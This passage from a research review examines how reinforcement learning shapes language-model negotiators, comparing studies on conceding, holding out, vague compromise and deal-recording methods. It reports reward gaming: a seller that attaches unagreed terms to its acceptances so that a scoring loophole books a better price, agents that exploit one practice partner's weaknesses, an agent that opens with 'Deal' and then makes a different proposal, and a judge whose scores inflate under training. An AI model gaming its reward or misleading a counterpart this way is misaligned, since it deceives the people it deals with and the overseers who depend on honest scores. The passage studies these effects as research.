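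Their account of the loss-making deals is plausible. Suppose that, of eight dialogues in a scenario without a bargaining range, one ends in a sale at a loss and seven end in a walk-away. If all eight are equally well formed and consistent, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. Training on them then doesn't correct a habit of closing deals that the model picks up in other scenarios. But this gap in the reward doesn't make loss-making sales inevitable, since the 14B seller trained on the same reward and sold at a loss in at most 0.25% of these negotiations at every stage.

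The falling surplus shares are harder to explain this way. Walking away is worth zero to these buyers and sellers, so a reward of zero for it does not distort the choice. For scenarios with a range, the average utility reward nearly equals the product in the table. A model that learned only from this part of the reward should give up surplus share only when it gains enough extra deals to raise the product.

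The 14B seller did that. After imitation it was losing at least half of its possible sales, and by conceding more it raised its product from 28.6% to 39.8% against GPT-4.1 and from 25.0% to 36.1% against o3-mini. These concessions were rational on average, and RL produced the behavior the reward favored. In the other six rows the product fell. The 8B buyer's product dropped from 35.2% to 14.2% against the counterpart it had trained with because it lost both deals and surplus share, which the utility reward cannot have encouraged.

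Part of the 14B result may come from one model learning both roles. Closing more often helped it as a seller, and it may have carried the habit over to buying, where it did worse as a result. Its product against GPT-4.1, averaged over the two roles, was 30.4% both before and after RL, because its gain as a seller cancelled its loss as a buyer. This explanation does not fit the 8B model, whose average fell from 38.9% to 19.5%.

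The remaining 1.5 points of the reward could have made up the difference. A drop of 19 percentage points lowers the reward by 0.19 in scenarios with a range, but by about 0.13 across all scenarios, because about 35% have no range and yield no utility. Somewhat cleaner commands and more consistent offers would be enough to offset that. The consistency check may also favour early acceptance, because a model that has refused nothing cannot later accept something worse. Fewer dialogues exceeded the length limit as the model learned to finish in fewer rounds, which is weak evidence of this. But the published results do not give the separate parts of the reward at each stage, so they do not show whether the total went up.

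The penalty for drifting away from a reference model, known as the KL term, should have helped preserve the imitation-trained model's firmness, because that model was the reference. The penalty was ten times heavier for the 8B model than for the 14B model, yet only the 8B model's average product fell.

After RL, 15 of the 16 deal rates and surplus shares in the table are within three points of the starting model's. If the reward had taught the models to concede, there would be no particular reason for them to stop at their old level. It looks more as if RL undid the imitation training.

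The paper reports that early in the RL runs, successful negotiations were rare and models accepted losing prices more than 30% of the time. Yet the imitation-trained models from which RL supposedly began closed 41% to 86% of feasible deals in the evaluation and almost never accepted a loss. Different conditions in training and evaluation might account for the mismatch, but the paper does not explain it.

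Bergemann and colleagues call the work a pilot, with two model sizes, one training counterpart and one RL algorithm. It shows that an RL stage can erase firmness a model learned by imitation, but not that rewarding a model for its own surplus teaches it to give in. A reward of that kind instead led He and colleagues' Craigslist bots to insist on their full target price.

### Repairs that nobody has tried on these models

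Bergemann and colleagues propose three changes, none of which they tested. One is an explicit penalty for a deal beyond the model's own limit. In the group with one sale at a loss and seven walk-aways, training now treats all eight outcomes alike. With the penalty, it would discourage the sale and favour the walk-aways. Liu and colleagues already train their buyer with a similar penalty for offers above its budget.

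Such a penalty should reduce loss-making deals, but it would do little to stop a seller from accepting $61 when its cost is $60, because a sale within the range isn't penalized. Poor but not irrational deals like this accounted for most of the surplus that the Qwen models lost.

Another proposal is to train against several counterparts, so that a model doesn't learn habits that suit only one. This may help with unfamiliar counterparts, but it is less likely to prevent the concessions seen here, because surplus shares fell even against GPT-4.1, the counterpart used in training.

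The last proposal is to train in stages, teaching the model to respect its limits before rewarding it for surplus. This might help the 8B seller, but the training would have to keep rewarding refusals after the first stage. Imitation had already nearly eliminated the seller's mistakes in cases without a range, and they came back during RL.

### How far models lean towards agreement before any of this

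Before any training with negotiation rewards, the 14B model already closed between 94.5% and 97.3% of feasible negotiations but captured only 13% to 39% of the range. Bergemann and colleagues say the model accepts poor terms because general-purpose training rewards fluency and agreeableness. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but other studies find a similar tendency in models with no special training in negotiation.

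*Talking terms*, a study of supply-chain bargaining, gave language models the same tasks people had done in an earlier experiment. The models bargained much as people did but were more inclined to reach agreement.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player privately valued differently. The language models made cautious offers that left much of the gain to the others, and other models usually accepted. People proposed trades closer to an even split and were refused more often. Total gains alone would not have shown this difference in style, because in the version with three kinds of chip the language models reached 62% of the largest possible joint gain and people reached 59%.

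Models may be this generous partly because they don't ask for anything in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued in a negotiation over several terms. The agents understood this early and accurately and often moved towards what the other side wanted, but they did not reliably secure gains on the terms that mattered most to them. Requiring them to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made single turns look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

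Giving in quickly does not even guarantee more deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, five leading models of 2025 played 15,000 negotiations against one another and against themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most yielding buyer, giving up an average of 67% of its remaining surplus in each round. It had the lowest surplus share of any buyer, 24.3%, and also the lowest deal rate, 86.4%.

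OpenAI's o3 was the firmest buyer and had both the largest share of the range, 47.2%, and the highest deal rate, 98.0%. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then came down fast, capturing 77.0% of the range and closing 95.6% of the time. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't prove that firmness caused the success, but they show that a high deal rate does not require giving the surplus away.

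Whether a model accepts a loss can also depend on how hard its counterpart pushes. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, although every model was instructed not to. Its average over all five buyers was 2.3%, which means that it accepted no losses with the other four.

High agreement rates can also exaggerate a model's leaning toward agreement. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba through a supply-contract game and found that 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement. A profitable deal always exists in that game, so ideal bargainers would agree every time. Deals in which one side lost money are better evidence of that leaning. They made up 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest group of models, 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest, although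 every agent had instructions to reject such deals.

Even these losses may come from miscalculation rather than eagerness to please. In 79% of the cases, the buyer paid too much because it had overestimated its expected revenue. The two models without a separate reasoning ability accounted for nearly all of the bad deals. Someone reading only the final contract would mistake these errors for capitulation.

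There is also evidence of the opposite failure, in which models don't reach a deal. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, had models bargain against copies of themselves in games where they earned nothing if they failed to agree. GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, reached agreement in only 28% of them, though the figure was lowered by a rule that a deal counted only if the two copies' private notes matched. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that an earlier study of consumer markets by Zhu and colleagues found both problems. Some agents exceeded their users' budgets, and others became deadlocked although a deal was possible.

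The same model may give in as the seller in one setup and as the buyer in another. When Shah and colleagues added details about the house and varied each side's time pressure and alternatives, the median price for GPT-4.1-nano was $235,000 in four of six scenarios, and this time the buyer gained nothing. The price was the same whether the instructions described a strong seller or a weak one.

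## Hard bargaining: what rewarding one's own gain teaches

Rewarding a model for its own gain usually teaches it to ask for more and concede more slowly. Researchers saw this in small neural networks before today's language models existed. They also saw the main drawback, which is that people walk away from a bargainer who won't compromise.

### An early agent that stopped giving in

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game of books, hats and balls that several later studies used. The researchers paid people to divide a handful of these items by exchanging messages. Each player had private values for the items, which totaled 10 points, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues and trained small networks to imitate them. The networks wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily.

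One copy of the imitator then practised against a fixed copy for 4,086 conversations. Its reward was the number of points it had at the end, or 0 if there was no deal. The researchers also tried a form of planning that pursues the same points without further training. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the one with the best expected result.

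| Agent | Points against the imitator | Deal rate | Points against people | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Against its practice partner, the trained agent raised its average score, which counts failed negotiations as 0, by 1.7 points without closing fewer deals. Against people, it got slightly more per deal than the imitator (6.4 points versus 6.2), but it closed so many fewer deals that its average was lower. With planning added, it got 8.0 points per deal and people got 7.1, but more than four in ten negotiations failed.

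The agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitator eventually gave in, but many people preferred getting no points to giving in. The agent that combined both methods also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then propose something else, which frustrated the people it negotiated with. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it was exploiting a pattern in the human dialogues, where messages that began this way usually came near the end and partners rarely answered them with more bargaining.

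### Practising with someone who refuses

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, attribute this failure to the practice partner. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a model that imitates them learns to agree almost regardless of the terms. In one of their examples, the imitator accepts a division that gives it 0 points and its opponent 8. An agent that practises with such a partner never learns that stubbornness can lose it the deal.

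They tested this by training six agents on the same game, one for each combination of two rewards and three practice partners. The selfish reward was the agent's own points. The fair reward was those points minus three quarters of the gap between the two sides' points, whichever side was ahead. The practice partner was the imitator, a selfish agent that had practised with the imitator, or a fair agent that had done the same. A dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides got 0 points. About 100 people then bargained with each agent.

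| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The three selfish agents differ only in their practice partner. The one trained with a stubborn partner lost half as many deals as the one trained with the imitator. It took less from each deal, 6.54 points instead of 6.96, but its average over all negotiations was no lower. The agents' own points did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not prove that the softer agent did better. It does suggest that the other agent's extra stubbornness gained it nothing with people and left those people about a point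 and a half worse off.

By the earlier definition, these concessions were rational and not capitulation. An own-surplus reward can therefore teach compromise, as long as refusing fails often enough during practice.

When two copies of the standard selfish agent bargained with each other, they averaged 1.07 points each. A deal was worth about 6.2 points to them, so they must have reached one only about one time in six. Two copies of the agent trained with a stubborn partner averaged 5.88.

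Chawla and colleagues found that training became unstable when the partner kept changing, which complicates using a variety of partners as a remedy. Lewis and colleagues had frozen their partner because, when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. Fixed partners remain common in work on much larger models, so those models have the same opportunity to exploit a partner's habits.

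### A buyer that learned to open at $10

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the buyer and seller both start as Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and only the buyer learns. The buyer practises on 802 Amazon products, with another 128 kept for testing. It has no human or model negotiations to imitate first. Its reward for a deal is

(budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

with limits at −1 and 1. When the budget is above the seller's cost, this is simply the surplus share. When it is below, no price suits both sides. The program stops the seller from going under its cost, so the formula gives −1 for any deal in such a case. Walking away scores 0, so this reward, unlike the one that Bergemann and colleagues used, makes a bad deal worse than none.

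Training ran for 60 updates, or about 31,000 negotiations, and the buyer's conduct changed in four phases.

At the start, the buyer opened close to its budget. During the first 12 updates, it learned that lower offers brought lower prices, and its opening offers fell steeply. Between updates 12 and 20, they fell so low that the seller kept refusing, conversations grew long, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The average reward stalled because a few excellent deals offset the many conversations that earned nothing. From update 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and the deal rate recovered. After that, its opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed near 90%.

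The own-surplus reward produced the concession in the third phase without any bonus for closing, because a moderate share of a likely deal was worth more than a large share of an unlikely one. The same trade-off led the buyer in the earlier calculation to demand half the range instead of all of it.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, since the buyer used longer conversations to talk the seller down. Their training curves are consistent with that explanation, but would look much the same if the buyer had only learned which sequence of offers this particular seller tends to accept.

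One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50, received a counter-offer of $60, and jumped to its limit of $56. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the bottle at that price. It captured about 79% of the range between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget, and would have captured none of it by paying $56.

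Across the test products, the buyer's surplus share on completed deals rose from 0.24 to 0.84, and its deal rate from 73% to 92%. The share of negotiations in which it exceeded its budget fell from 10.4% to 0.1%. The table compares the buyer with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, first against the seller used in training and then against GPT-5.4 as the seller.

| Seller | Buyer | Deal rate | Average reward |
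|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Untrained Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-30B | Trained Qwen3-30B | 92.0% | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4 | 91.8% | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4 | Untrained Qwen3-30B | 60.5% | −0.274 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.182 |

The stronger seller roughly halved the reward of both the trained buyer and GPT-5.4, so the trained buyer's drop alone doesn't show that it had merely memorised its practice partner. But GPT-5.4 reached a deal about 91% of the time with either seller, while the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%. The trained buyer kept pressing as hard as before, and the stronger seller refused more often.

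The paper gives 0.408 as both the average reward and the surplus share on completed deals in this test. A quarter of the negotiations failed, so at least one figure must be wrong. If the share is correct, the average reward was at most about 0.31, still above GPT-5.4's 0.182.

The buyer also did well when the researchers told the seller to beg, insult or refuse almost everything. Against the stubborn seller, the buyer's average reward fell to 0.117, compared with −0.369 for the untrained model and about zero for GPT-5.4. The buyer had trained against a cooperative seller but could still bargain with a difficult one, although it had much less to gain.

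### The same lesson in six games

Hua and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, separately on each of six games. They used PPO, the method with a critic, and gave a reward only when each game ended. They tested each trained version on the game it had trained on, and the average score over the six games rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the level of GPT-4.1.

| Game | What the parties settle | Untrained | Trained |
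|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood for camping | 0.476 | 0.503 |
| Craigslist | The price of a second-hand item | 0.318 | 0.583 |
| Job Interview | Salary and four other terms | 0.479 | 0.594 |
| Calendar | The time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 |
| Marketplace | The price of a purchase | 0.174 | 0.838 |

The change was clearest in the Craigslist games, where the model as buyer opened below its own target price 3% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. Hua and colleagues measure offers on a scale from the buyer's target to the listing price. The table below converts their averages into dollars for an item listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $209.

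| Stage | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Openings below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

In an actual game with these prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and accepted $190.

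Imitation accounts for most of the change in openings, from 3% to 71%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the first offer further and slowed the concessions that followed. When Hua and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Craigslist without the imitation stage, the model did not improve, because it almost never made a low first offer and a reward can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes produces. Liu and colleagues' larger buyer did not need the imitation stage, so how well a reward works on its own seems to depend on the starting model as well as the game.

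Marketplace training also began with imitation. The untrained buyer opened at an average of 96% of the most it could pay and disclosed its limit or budget in 62% of its first messages. The trained buyer opened at 36% of its limit and almost never disclosed it.

In the camping game, reinforcement learning started directly from the untrained model and reduced the share of games in which the model conceded too much from 17.3% to 13.6%. In a separate run, imitation alone raised that share to 29.4%. The untrained model might ask for all three packages of food and, after one refusal, settle for one. The model trained with reinforcement learning more often kept the supplies it needed most and made concessions on the others.

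A model can hold out for better terms without reaching fewer deals. In the book-and-hat game, the untrained model sometimes responded to a refusal by accepting items worth nothing to it, or by repeating its proposal until the other side left. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems. With it, 0.5% of the model's games ended without a deal and 2.5% earned no points, compared with 4.5% and 4.7% for a version trained by imitation. In the job game, the share of contracts that gave the worker its preferred workplace rose from 39% to about 70%, and refusals rose from at most 3% of the model's moves to about 20%.

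### Fewer meetings, but better ones

Calendar is the clearest case in which reaching agreement less often served the user better. The share of games that ended with a meeting fell from 92% to 74%, but the share that secured the user's favourite available time rose from 16% to 38%, and the share worth nothing to the user fell from 63% to 35%.

That last figure understates the improvement, because a game without a meeting also scores 0. Excluding those games, meetings at the worst possible time fell from about 55% of all games to about 9%. A meeting at the worst time earns the same reward as no meeting, so the model loses nothing by refusing when that is the only alternative. A real user might disagree, since a badly timed meeting with an important client may be better than none.

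For the "before" figures, Hua and colleagues used the model they had trained on Marketplace in place of the original model, because the Marketplace model had not yet practised scheduling. Its average score on Calendar, 0.268, was close to the original model's 0.301, so the substitution probably distorts the comparison only a little.

The stand-in was the same model that had learned to open at 36% of its limit when buying, yet it accepted nearly any meeting it was offered. The firmness it had learned about prices did not extend to appointments.

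Other results confirm that the lesson is narrow, and that rewarding a model for its own gain in one kind of negotiation can make it worse at another. Craigslist and Marketplace are both price negotiations. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. But training on Calendar cut the Craigslist score to 0.167 and the job score from 0.479 to 0.311.

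### Why a penalty for failure did not lead to surrender

Tabacof and Joglekar give a seller a reward of −0.3 when a negotiation fails, which should push it towards accepting poor terms. They trained four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, as sellers negotiating with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations against two buyers it had not trained with, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra.

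The score in the table ranges from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's best contract. The standard learning rate was the same for all four sizes, and a second set of runs used triple that rate. The deal rate after training comes from the runs at the standard learning rate.

| Seller's size | Deal rate before training | Deal rate after | Score before | Gain at standard rate | Gain at triple rate |
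|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 93.9% | 90.9% | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

The three larger sellers nearly always reached a deal before training, partly because the instructions told each party that any deal above its reservation value was better than none.

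A penalty for failure has little effect when failures are so rare. At a deal rate of 99.7%, about 98% of groups of eight dialogues contain no failure. In those groups the penalty does not affect the comparison, and the update favours the deals with the best terms for the seller. As in the earlier example with the softer counterpart, the trained side had no reason to make concessions to reach agreement.

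The penalty would matter if tougher terms drove buyers away. Suppose a seller that closes every deal, at an average of 0.54, finds a way to get 0.59 from each deal it closes. With a payoff of −0.3 for each lost deal, the change raises its average payoff as long as it loses fewer than about 5.6% of its deals. Without the penalty, the limit is about 8.5%. The penalty therefore makes the seller more cautious, but the seller can still gain by pressing for better terms.

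Even the smallest seller, which was the most exposed to the penalty, became harder to deal with. At the standard learning rate, its average deal improved from 0.469 to 0.496, but its deal rate fell by three percentage points. The extra failures cancelled almost all the benefit of the better terms, so its gain was only +0.001.

At the triple rate, training also made the two largest sellers more likely to name specific terms in their first message. The 12B seller went from doing so in 2.4% of negotiations to 76.6%, and the 31B seller from 26.0% to 99.7%. Those opening terms would have earned them about 0.75, which is about 0.13 more than the final deals did. This looks like the tactic of starting high and coming down. It cannot be the only way to gain, though, because the 4.5B seller improved the most and opened with terms in only 20.7% of negotiations.

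After training at the triple rate, the 12B seller scored 0.601, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra as sellers under the same rules. The untrained 12B seller had already matched both of them, so training accounts only for its lead. The gains were less certain in used-car sales, which the researchers had left out of training. Only two of the eight gains there were distinguishable from zero, although each test covered just 128 negotiations.

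### Skill, or a soft opponent?

A fixed model may concede too easily. If so, these gains reflect the counterpart's weakness more than the trained model's skill, and a model that learned to exploit that weakness could fail against other counterparts.

This clearly happened to one of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, another 2.3B model trained at ten times the standard learning rate. Its overall score rose by 0.050. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, but its change of −0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5 was indistinguishable from zero. Its practice buyers were both GPT models, so it seems to have learned something that works on GPT models but not on Claude. The researchers tested only one buyer from each company, so they cannot tell whether the whole GPT family shares the weakness or only these particular models.

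The seller bargained much as the 2017 agents had. In most of the talks that failed, it repeated the same stock refusal to make concessions in all twelve of its turns. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 87.6%, while the value of its average deal rose from 0.469 to 0.582. It became this stubborn despite the penalty for failure, presumably because the practice buyers gave way often enough that refusing to concede still raised its average reward.

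The same reward also produced a seller without this flaw. The 31B model trained at the triple rate closed every deal, and its scores against the two buyers differed by only 0.002. It had changed more during training than the exploitative 2.3B seller, by a standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. Testing against an unrelated buyer therefore showed which seller had learned a trick, while the amount of change did not.

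So the objection does not explain all the gains. Liu and colleagues' buyer also outscored GPT-5.4 against a seller that neither buyer had trained with. But the objection limits what the gains imply about people, because all three of these recent studies tested their models against other models. Lewis and colleagues' agent and He and colleagues' Craigslist bots had practised with partners that gave in, and both lost deals when they met people. Today's language models may do better when they hold out, since they can argue and adjust far more flexibly than those agents could, but none of these experiments tests that.

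### Why did other runs lose surplus?

Bergemann and colleagues also rewarded their Qwen3 models for surplus, but the models gave up much of what they had learned to keep during imitation training. The obvious differences do not fully explain this.

| Study | Model before reinforcement learning | What the reward counts | Reward for no deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Had imitated a stronger negotiator | Surplus for 1.0 of 2.5 points; the rest for format and consistency | 0 from the surplus part | Smaller surplus shares |
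| Liu and colleagues | No negotiation training | Surplus, with penalties for breaking rules | 0 | Larger share and more deals |
| Hua and colleagues, Craigslist | Had imitated example negotiations | Surplus | 0 if time runs out | Lower openings, slower concessions |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | No negotiation training | Surplus, with small deductions | −0.3 | Better terms at most sizes |

Bergemann and colleagues suspected that the payoff of zero for walking away caused the surrender. Liu and colleagues' buyer had the same payoff and learned to hold out, so that payoff is not enough to cause surrender. The imitation stage is not enough either, because Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer also had one and became firmer during reinforcement learning. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since a 4B model gained where 8B and 14B models lost.

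The makeup of the reward is a more plausible explanation, because a model could earn more than half the maximum reward without getting a good price only in Bergemann and colleagues' runs.

The training settings are another possibility. Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller gained nothing at one learning rate, gained modestly at three times that rate, and learned to exploit its practice partners at ten times. A single run at one setting is therefore weak evidence of what a reward teaches in general. The counterparts also differed, and Chawla and colleagues' experiment shows that changing only the practice partner can halve the number of failed negotiations.

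Chawla and colleagues varied only the practice partner, and Tabacof and Joglekar varied the learning rate, but neither study used the same models and reward as the training that lost surplus. None of these papers isolates the cause of that loss. A direct test would repeat Bergemann and colleagues' training from the same imitation-trained models, against the same counterpart, but keep only the surplus part of the reward.

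## Vague compromise, and how the settlement is recorded

A negotiator who neither gives in nor holds out can still close a deal through *vague compromise*, which means avoiding the dispute with ambiguous wording, missing terms or a mechanical split. Suppose the buyer and seller in the running example settle on $80 but disagree about who pays for delivery. They could write "delivery on fair terms", which each side can read in its own favour, or leave delivery out of the contract. They could also split the cost equally without noticing that the seller's van passes the buyer's house every day and could drop the item off for almost nothing.

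Ambiguous wording and missing terms hide a disagreement, and they earn a reward only if the method of recording the deal accepts them. With a mechanical split, both sides know exactly what they get, but they may get less than they could have. Whether training discourages that depends on what the reward measures.

### What it costs to split everything in half

Suppose two firms share a building and must divide the parking and the storage space. Firm A values all the parking at 8 points and all the storage at 2. Firm B values all the parking at 2 and all the storage at 8.

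| Settlement | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A gets the parking, B gets the storage | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A gets the parking and half the storage | 9 | 4 | 13 |

An agreement-only reward is the same for all three settlements. A fairness reward based on the gap between the two sides, like the one He and colleagues gave their Craigslist bots, is the same for the split and the trade, because the gap is zero in both. A joint-value reward favours the trade. An own-surplus reward for firm A also favours the trade over the split, but is even higher if A takes half the storage as well.

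Training a model on its own gain seems to reduce this kind of waste. Lewis and colleagues counted how many deals were efficient, meaning that neither side could gain without the other losing. Only 49.6% of deals between two imitators were efficient. Training one of them on its own points raised the figure to 58.6%, and adding planning raised it to 74.8%, close to the 76.9% that people reached with each other. This evidence is indirect, since a deal can be inefficient without being an even split.

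The results for Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers are more mixed. Their contracts combine terms on which the two sides want opposite things, such as price, with terms on which a trade can help both. At the standard learning rate, the 12B and 31B sellers' gains came mainly from the buyer, whose losses equaled 88% and 93% of those gains, and joint value barely changed. At triple the rate, the buyer's losses were 55% and 48% of the seller's gains, and joint value rose by about 0.04 on a scale where 2 would mean that both sides got their ideal contract.

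In Cosentino and colleagues' simulated car sales, knowing the other side's priorities raised the joint score only slightly. On a similar scale, the score was 1.096 when neither side knew the other's priorities and 1.148 when both did. When only the seller knew, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse.

### Four ways to record a deal

The table shows when ambiguous wording or a missing term can earn an agreement-only reward. It leaves out mechanical splits because they count as valid deals under all of these methods unless a judge marks them down.

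| How the deal is recorded | Ambiguous wording | Missing term |
|---|---|---|
| A binding price field | Cannot settle the price | Costs nothing if the term has no field |
| Separate final choices that must match | Earns nothing if the choices differ | Impossible if the form covers every item |
| A running list of named terms | Only listed values count | The deal closes without it |
| A judge who reads the text | Pays if the judge accepts it | Pays if the judge overlooks it |

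Liu and colleagues' buyer makes formal offers, so "something around $80" should count as a badly formatted message. But the program checks only the price, so the reward would be the same if the two sides left delivery or returns unclear in their messages.

Lewis and colleagues' game has a stricter rule. When one side signals that they have a deal, each side separately records who gets which items, and both score 0 if their records differ. Suppose they agree to "split the balls evenly" when there are three balls. If each side picks one of the two possible readings at random, their records match half the time, so a deal worth 6 points is worth only 3 on average. The planning agent accounts for this risk by multiplying the points from a division by the probability that the dialogue leads to it, so a message that leaves the division in doubt scores lower than a clear message for the same number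 of points.

Two readers can give matching answers even when the wording is unclear. Lewis and colleagues' agents all learned from the same human dialogues, so they may share a reading that an outsider would miss. Requiring matching answers also makes the deal rate harder to interpret, because misunderstandings and refusals both count as failures. Davidson and colleagues' low agreement rate for GPT-4 is hard to interpret for this reason.

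Tabacof and Joglekar's program keeps a *ledger*, a running list of every term that either side has formally proposed, with its latest value. The buyer sees the list along with the seller's message, and accepting closes the deal on whatever the list contains. In one test negotiation, the two sides settled five of the ten terms (the car's model, interior, price, service plan and accessories). They never mentioned the other five, but the program still recorded a deal.

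A missing term adds 0 to each side's score before the program rescales it, and 0 is not always the worst result. Suppose a warranty term adds 0.10 to the seller's score at the level the seller wants and subtracts 0.05 at the level the buyer wants. Leaving the term out gives the seller 0, which is a third of the way from its worst result to its best. A seller that expects to lose the argument about the warranty would therefore score higher by never raising it.

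Tabacof and Joglekar did not test whether their sellers learned to do this. There is some evidence that training made them more explicit, at least in their first messages. In first messages that named any terms, the 12B and 31B sellers trained at the triple rate named more than six on average, or about 70% of the possible terms.

The program can also miss a term that both sides consider settled. If a seller writes "delivery_day" instead of "delivery", the entry appears in the ledger but earns no score, and the program counts delivery as missing. Depending on the seller, between 27% and 55% of deals closed with at least one unrecognised term. A researcher who used missing terms to measure vagueness would have to correct for these naming errors.

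### An acceptance that changed the deal

The ledger had a more serious flaw during training. A seller could attach terms to its acceptance, and the program added them to the ledger before closing the deal. If a buyer offered $40,000 for a car, the seller could reply with an acceptance that listed the price as $45,000, and the program would score the sale at $45,000 without giving the buyer a chance to refuse.

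Tabacof and Joglekar closed this loophole in their tests by ignoring any terms attached to an acceptance, but some sellers kept attaching them. Untrained sellers and those trained at the standard rate attached terms to 0–5% of their closing acceptances, while the 2.3B seller trained at ten times that rate did so in 56% of its closing acceptances.

This is a loophole in the record rather than vagueness, because the attached terms were exact but the buyer had not agreed to them. The high figure suggests that the seller learned a habit that was rewarded during training, although the researchers did not isolate the cause. Some of the attached terms may also have come from this seller's general breakdown in formatting.

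### When a model judges the agreement

A judge can reward or penalise things that a price field or a ledger doesn't record, including unclear wording. But under Anantaprayoon and colleagues' scoring, a vague resolution that earned 2 out of 5 would still score higher than a breakdown, and it would score lower than a specific resolution only if the judge detected the vagueness and penalised it.

Research on other social tasks shows that a judge's scores can become less reliable once a model trains on them. *SOTOPIA* (2023) is a collection of role-played situations in which two characters pursue private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to imitate highly rated conversations, first GPT-4's and then its own. People and GPT-4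 both rated the trained model on the 14 hardest situations.

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

GPT-4 rated the trained model 1.42 points higher than people did, but rated its own conversations only 0.64 points higher than people did. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's grew as training raised GPT-4's ratings. People also found the trained model more believable and better at relationships than the original, so the improvement was partly real.

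Wang and colleagues did not establish what GPT-4 was overrating. Vague promises to cooperate could have contributed, but so could a friendly tone or confident claims of success.

### Statements written to win approval

Studies of statements written to win a group's approval come closer to testing for vagueness. These studies score a statement well if people endorse it, whether or not it settles anything.

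In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK for their opinions on public policy. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements for each group. A second model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, and the program chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement. Choosing among finished statements favours text similar to what reinforcement learning would favour, although it is not reinforcement learning.

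One of their examples, picked at random from statements on divisive questions, concerns speed limits. One person wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted some lower limits in built-up areas, and a third was mostly satisfied. The chosen statement called current limits appropriate and proposed teaching drivers about fuel use and pollution and enforcing limits more strictly near places such as schools. It took a clear position, but it dropped both requests for lower limits and turned the first person's worry about pollution into a case for driver education.

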